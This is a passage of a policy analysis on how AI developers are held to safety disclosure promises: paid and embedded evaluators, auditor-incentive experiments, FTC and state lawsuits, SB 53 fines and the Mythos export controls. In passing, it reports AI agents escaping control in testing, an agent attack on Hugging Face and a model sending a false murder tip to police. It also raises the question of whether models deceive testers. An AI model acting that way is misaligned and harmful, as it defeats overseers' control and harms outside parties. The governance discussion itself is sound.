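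For embedded evaluation the damage may not depend much on who is right. An engineer who knows about a problem will remember that the man whose job was to deal with METR lost it, and that he says his dealings with METR were the reason. According to the letter, current staff were already afraid to speak. Apollo's terms add to the difficulty. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches its team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so somebody who wants to report something quietly can't really use this route. METR's proposal for private interviews would help, and so would an explicit promise that talking to an evaluator is never by itself grounds for dismissal. (The whistleblower laws described earlier might not protect a conversation that reveals no illegal act.)

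### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

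Accenture's role appears to fail that test. It might satisfy Anthropic's own criteria, which are that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, because Accenture earns about $70 billion a year and could lose Anthropic as a customer without much trouble. But the people who run the joint business group have their own targets, and a harsh report from their colleagues at Faculty would not help them meet those targets. The open letter's rule addresses this conflict of interest better than a test of dependence does.

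Financial auditors have faced a similar conflict of interest. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work. It approved accounts that turned out to be badly false, and after Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. The fees alone don't prove that Andersen was lenient. Stronger evidence that payment changes what auditors report requires varying the payment while keeping other conditions as similar as possible.

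Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and send the results to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The experiment covered 473 plants over two years and assigned about half of them at random to different rules:

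1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose.
2. A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of a proper audit.
3. Independent engineers measured some of the same chimneys again without warning the auditor.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as though auditors had chosen numbers that would pass. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest at the plants where the new rules applied, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.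 Those plants then cut their pollution, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. Gujarat later adopted random assignment.

The experiment changed four things together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. It also had two advantages that AI evaluation lacks. First, smoke has a measurable density and the limit was a number, so an engineer could take a second reading and show that an auditor was wrong. Nobody can yet check a claim such as "this model would not subvert its developers" with the same confidence. Second, the reports went to a regulator with power over the plants.

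Some of the Gujarat experiment's design would still transfer. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a body outside their control could appoint evaluators and have a second team repeat part of each evaluation. Random appointment would be harder, since perhaps a handful of organisations can do this work and their skills differ. The six signatories of the Accord choose their own auditors, much as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment.

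The nonprofits have mostly dealt with the payment problem by refusing fees. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, devices and workspace. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary and required METR to approve the final text. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can probably risk displeasing a developer.

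But even an unpaid evaluator has to stay welcome, as did the commission that verified the IRA's disarmament, because Anthropic and OpenAI both choose which evaluators to let in. Personal ties also matter, since evaluators and developers' safety teams belong to a small field in which people often change employers.

### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place in the largest American banks. METR's staff have desks and access at Anthropic, as examiners do at a bank, but they are there because Anthropic invited them. Bank examiners work for the government, which can order a bank to change its conduct. The bank can't pick its examiners, refuse them its records or end their stay because it dislikes a finding.

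Even examiners with these powers miss problems. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a US Senate subcommittee report, examines how the bank lost at least $6.2 billion on a credit derivatives portfolio in 2012. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the bank's regulators, had about 65 examiners on site. The bank did not tell them when the portfolio grew tenfold in 2011, and it omitted the portfolio's data from its routine reports. When they asked questions, it gave them broad reassurances. The examiners also failed to follow up when some expected reports did not arrive.

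A team ten times the size of METR's, with legal backing, overlooked an omission that a checklist of expected documents might have revealed. Embedded evaluators could keep such a checklist, recording which reports are due each month and publishing how many arrive.

Examiners can also become less critical of a company the longer they work inside it. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why it had not seen the financial crisis coming. His report described a culture of too much deference to banks, and one interviewee had seen "capture" set in within three weeks of starting the job. Regulators rotate examiners between banks partly for this reason. AI evaluators could also rotate between companies, but each newcomer would need weeks to learn how a company's systems work, and Transluce's whole pilot lasts six weeks.

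### Whether the findings reach a government

Bank examiners report to the government, and the public sees very little of what they find. Embedded evaluators at AI companies instead report publicly, and the terms that they and the companies have published do not appear to give any government office more information than the public gets. Officials will receive METR's report on Anthropic at the same time as everyone else, with the same passages omitted.

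Independent evaluation inside a company can leave the government uninformed, as Transluce's pilot shows most clearly. Its complete, unredacted findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, while the public version can cover only released models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model had deceived its testers, the committee would know, but government officials would learn of it only if OpenAI chose to report it or if a court or legislature later demanded the findings.

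An agreement could require evaluators to send the unredacted report to a named agency on the day the board committee receives it. But employees might then speak less freely to the evaluators, and companies might restrict the evaluators' access further. Limiting the requirement to findings above an agreed level of danger would reduce both problems.

According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight on the grounds that the US government currently lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. That may well be true, given the American testing agency's small budget. But reading a finished assessment takes far less capacity than producing one, and even a small agency could read a few a year.

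## What a developer faces if it breaks an agreement

None of the published American arrangements states a penalty for a developer that breaks its commitments, so any consequence has to come from outside the agreement and could be as mild as an awkward news story. The harshest measure so far was a set of restrictions that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, but a broken disclosure agreement doesn't seem to have prompted it.

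### Bad publicity

Anyone with convincing evidence can publicise a broken promise. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, that the team had never received it. The company took some criticism and its business kept growing. That promise was not about disclosure, but it included a number and was easy to understand. Most broken disclosure promises would be harder for the public to follow and probably less embarrassing.

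Unlike a journalist, Congress can compel a developer to hand over documents. The law firm briefing *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, 2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will use hearings and subpoenas from January, and will ask developers how they test models before release. A committee doesn't have to show that a company broke a promise before demanding its documents. It can't fine the company for what they contain, but it can publish them, and other authorities can then use them.

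### Losing government business

A government can stop buying from a developer it no longer trusts. CAISI could also stop testing the developer's models, but it would lose its own access to them.

According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration has been fighting in court to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", in a conflict that began in February. Anthropic and the Defense Department had disagreed over limits that Anthropic wanted on military use of its models. The dispute was about contract terms, not concealment, but other developers will still have noticed how much a bad relationship with one department can harm them.

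A contract can also make a voluntary promise binding. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. If a $100 million contract required a developer to certify every quarter that it had reported all serious incidents, and the developer knowingly certified this falsely, it could owe $300 million if a court treated the whole contract price as the loss. An employee who exposes the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered, which would help expose omissions that no inspector can see.

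The government would have to prove that the company knew the certificate was false and that the falsehood mattered to the decision to pay. An agency that learned of a missing report and kept paying would weaken its case.

### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices even if no law mentions AI. Under its long-standing test, it must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and mattered to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

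The FTC has enforced voluntary promises this way before. Companies could choose whether to join Privacy Shield, a scheme for moving personal data from Europe to the United States, but the FTC brought cases against those that falsely claimed to take part.

The White House Accord could give the FTC similar cases. If a signatory announced that it had hired an independent auditor and the auditor turned out to be its own subsidiary, the FTC could base a case on that false statement of fact. A case over a promise of "robust" controls would be much harder, because the FTC would have to persuade a court that customers took the word as a factual claim. If a company meant a promise when it made it but openly dropped it later, the change alone would also be a weak basis for a deception case.

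Showing that a claim mattered to customers is particularly difficult when the claim is a promise to disclose. A bank choosing an AI supplier may care a great deal whether the supplier's test agents can escape, but not whether the supplier sent a report to CAISI on time.

Deception law helps even less when the promise is in an unpublished agreement, since no customer has read it. Criminal law partly fills this gap, because knowingly giving a federal agency a false statement on an important point can bring up to five years in prison. But silence is generally a crime only where the company already had a legal duty to speak, and a voluntary agreement may not create one. A developer that falsified a test result for CAISI would therefore take a much bigger legal risk than one that never mentioned the test.

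The FTC's first remedy is also weak. It usually can't impose a fine for a first deception offence, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of making companies repay money. It usually gets an order that tells the company to stop and often lasts 20 years. The FTC can seek fines if the company breaks that order. Facebook paid nothing in 2011 when it settled charges that it had misled users about their privacy. It paid $5 billion for violating that settlement, but only in 2019, and eight years is a very long time in AI.

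### The FTC's 2026 investigation

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Her unnamed source says the agency also plans to make senior executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but declined to say more (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

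The marketing documents may be the most useful for a deception case, because the FTC could compare a company's claims to customers about its safeguards with its incident records. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the agency will look at unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs, even if the company broke no promise. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July.

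Whether the FTC brings a case over a broken agreement depends partly on the White House. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who also helps lead the task force that set the Accord's deadlines, has said that companies should answer for harm their tools cause, so he may well intend to bring one. But at the end of June the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will, so a president who wanted a friendly deal with the companies could now stop a case. This lowers q, the chance that the government imposes a penalty after it detects a breach.

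### California's case against OpenAI

State attorneys general can also bring deception cases, and they have moved faster. Eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws on 14 October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The suit concerns what OpenAI told users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

California's suit of 16 November deals much more directly with broken safety promises. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, then failed to follow its own internal policies. It calls the Hugging Face attack entirely foreseeable. It also complains that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, public information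 and a few dozen redacted messages, and wouldn't describe all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the dispute.

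The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If each of 80 cases were one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be hundreds of millions of dollars if each misleading message to a customer were a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 violations.

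Four campaign groups are asking the same San Francisco court for injunctions against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under that law, and they have to show that they lost money or property themselves. But they don't need a prosecutor's permission to sue, so a government that prefers to stay on good terms with developers can't end the matter by choosing not to sue.

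### Laws that set their own fines

Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes California's SB 53 as the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Main disclosure duties | Must the developer hire an auditor? | Start date | Maximum fine |
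|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | No, but it has to describe its use of outside evaluators | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | No | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
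| EU AI Act | Tell the European Commission about the model; report serious incidents without undue delay; supply documents on request | No, but the Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, which Crowell & Moring identifies as a difference from the other states. California passed laws in 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. Validation should make it easier to tell a rigorous auditor from one that defers to the developer, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to hire an auditor.

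Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework. This makes the company's promises binding, but the company still writes the framework and can amend it as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. If a company can be fined for breaking its own rules, it has a reason to word them so vaguely that violations are hard to establish.

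The Hugging Face attack exposed a bigger gap in SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Most incidents that SB 53 requires developers to report involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack hurt nobody. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked California to extend it to models in training and testing. Its proposed definition covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face attack, but perhaps not the false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which involved no break-in.

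California sued OpenAI in November under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state had already been preparing for more AI cases, and in 2025 its attorney general announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". More investigators raise p, the chance of detection, even if the maximum fine stays the same.

In October, the U.S. president's task force responded to Anthropic's use of government systems by announcing what Curi calls an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately. It is unclear which law would punish a company that ignored the mandate.

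### How far the fines deter

A developer can expect to lose more than it gains by concealing something when p × L > G, where p is the probability of detection, L is the loss if the concealment is detected, and G is the gain from concealing it. In the earlier example, reporting an alarming test result would cost a developer $200 million in delay. The fine for a single violation of SB 53 is at most $1 million, so a company that thought only about the fine would conceal the result even if detection were certain. The same is true of the RAISE Act's $3 million fine.

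These fines are large enough to deter developers from breaching duties that cost little to meet. With a 50% chance of detection, a $1 million fine outweighs any gain below $500,000, and a company probably saves less than that by skipping a form or publishing its framework late. American state law therefore gives developers a decent reason to do the paperwork but very little reason to report a result that would delay a launch.

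The maximum European fine rises with a company's turnover. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of $40 billion could owe $1.2 billion, so concealing the $200 million result would lose money on average if the chance of being caught and fined in full exceeded 17%. For a developer with a turnover of $5 billion, the maximum would be $150 million, and concealment would be profitable even if the developer were certain to be caught. This is a little perverse, since a smaller company trying to catch up may be the most tempted to hide something. These figures are maximums, and a regulator imposing its first fine on a well-funded company with good lawyers may settle for much less.

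A fine is only part of L. Breaking an agreement can also lead to lawsuits, lost customers and a congressional hearing, which may cost the developer more than the fine.

### What Congress might add

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that was before Congress in late October, would put much of the Accord into law. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's subjects include internal risk management, corporate governance and independent outside evaluation. If the bill passed, a signatory that skipped its audit would be breaking the law rather than a pledge.

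Congress has very little time to pass the bill before its present term ends on 3 January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The new majorities may be more supportive, and WilmerHale expects much more AI legislation in general, but President Trump could veto whatever they pass.

A federal law could also weaken the overall system if it replaced stricter state laws. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) counts three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI. A national act would clearly improve on SB 53 if it included audits and serious fines, but not if it copied the Accord's vague wording and cancelled the state laws.

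### The restrictions on Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, a related model, and the public lost access to both.

Export controls restrict what may leave the country, but Americans lost access too, probably because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. A company with millions of online customers can't easily check everyone's nationality. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, a contemporary account by Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports that Anthropic's own employees were among those who later got Mythos back, which fits this explanation.

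Access returned in steps. On 26 June the government told Anthropic that it could restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, named in a list attached to a letter from the commerce secretary. Access to Fable returned a few days later and, according to thezvi, needed approval from the NSA and the Pentagon. De Mooy says the whole shutdown lasted nineteen days, which would mean it ended on about 1 July.

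The main worry was hacking. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who criticised how the government handled the episode, accepted that the security problem was real. The Center for American Progress thinks the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have imposed them. But it points to the Defense Department's existing fight with Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision. The Center names no disclosure promise that Anthropic had broken.

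Ball says CAISI, the agency with agreements to test these models, was under a stop-work order for most of the episode. If so, the officials best placed to judge the evidence did not decide what to do with it.

### Is the pre-release review voluntary?

Executive Order 14409 rules out using its review as a basis for mandatory licensing. Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department used a different power to do something quite similar. A developer reading the order in late June could reasonably have wondered how much protection it gave.

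OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It had planned a general launch but said it held back at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved the launch. Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that these steps amount to licensing, with a threat behind every request. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Ball thought the White House had improvised an involuntary approval system and would refuse approval by default until it had rules.

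There is still a case, though a narrower one, for calling the arrangement "voluntary". OpenAI agreed to the request, and no public order compelled it. Both episodes also took place before officials completed the review framework in August, so they are evidence of what the administration can do rather than how the framework operates. A developer might now be able to decline a review and launch its model without consequences. No public case has tested this, partly because outsiders don't know which models the review covers.

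On the public evidence, the review is voluntary in law, but a sensible company would hesitate to refuse it. It may protect developers less than an ordinary licensing system, where applicants can usually read the criteria, demand a decision and appeal. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the executive restricts a model, which would give developers more protection than they have under the nominally voluntary system. He also worries that a secret process lets a president favour a friendly company or political party, though he doesn't claim that this has happened.

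### Punishing a breach or punishing candour

The power to stop a release is the only American sanction discussed here that is clearly large enough to outweigh a delayed launch. If officials use it against a company that hid a dangerous ability, it raises L, the loss from being caught. But using it against a company that reported such an ability raises G, the gain from concealment, because hiding the ability could then keep the release from being stopped.

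Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shutdown costs a developer $1 billion and that an honest report has a 40% chance of leading to one. Concealing the ability then saves the developer $400 million on average. If the chance of detection is 10%, the loss after detection has to exceed $4 billion to make concealment more expensive than honesty. If officials would order a limited release costing $250 million instead of a shutdown, the expected saving from concealment would fall to $100 million, and the loss after detection would only have to exceed $1 billion.

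The Fable episode looks more like a penalty for reporting a dangerous ability than for hiding one. Anthropic publicly described what Mythos could do, and two months later it lost the right to sell the model. Ball thought it was backwards to blame the people who had pointed out the problem. Officials may still have been right to act, because a model that can break into banks is dangerous even if its developer is honest about it. But other developers saw a company lose access to its market after announcing a dangerous ability, and they have not seen a company penalized as heavily for hiding one.

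Litigation has a similar effect. California's complaint relies on what OpenAI admitted to the attorney general about its 80-odd losses of control, and cites OpenAI's own published research on how hard its models are to supervise. Using this material is fair, and some of it may be the best evidence available, but a lawyer at another company will see that disclosures can be used against the company that makes them. WilmerHale already advises clients to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments", and to check that any commitment matches what they tell regulators. Companies that follow this advice may make fewer useful promises as well as fewer false ones.

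In the United States, a pilot who unintentionally breaks an aviation rule can report it within ten days to a programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator will normally not suspend the pilot's licence for it. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could offer similar protection, though the time limit would matter a good deal. Under a ten-day limit, OpenAI's email to Australia about the Medicare portal would have arrived almost three weeks too late to qualify.
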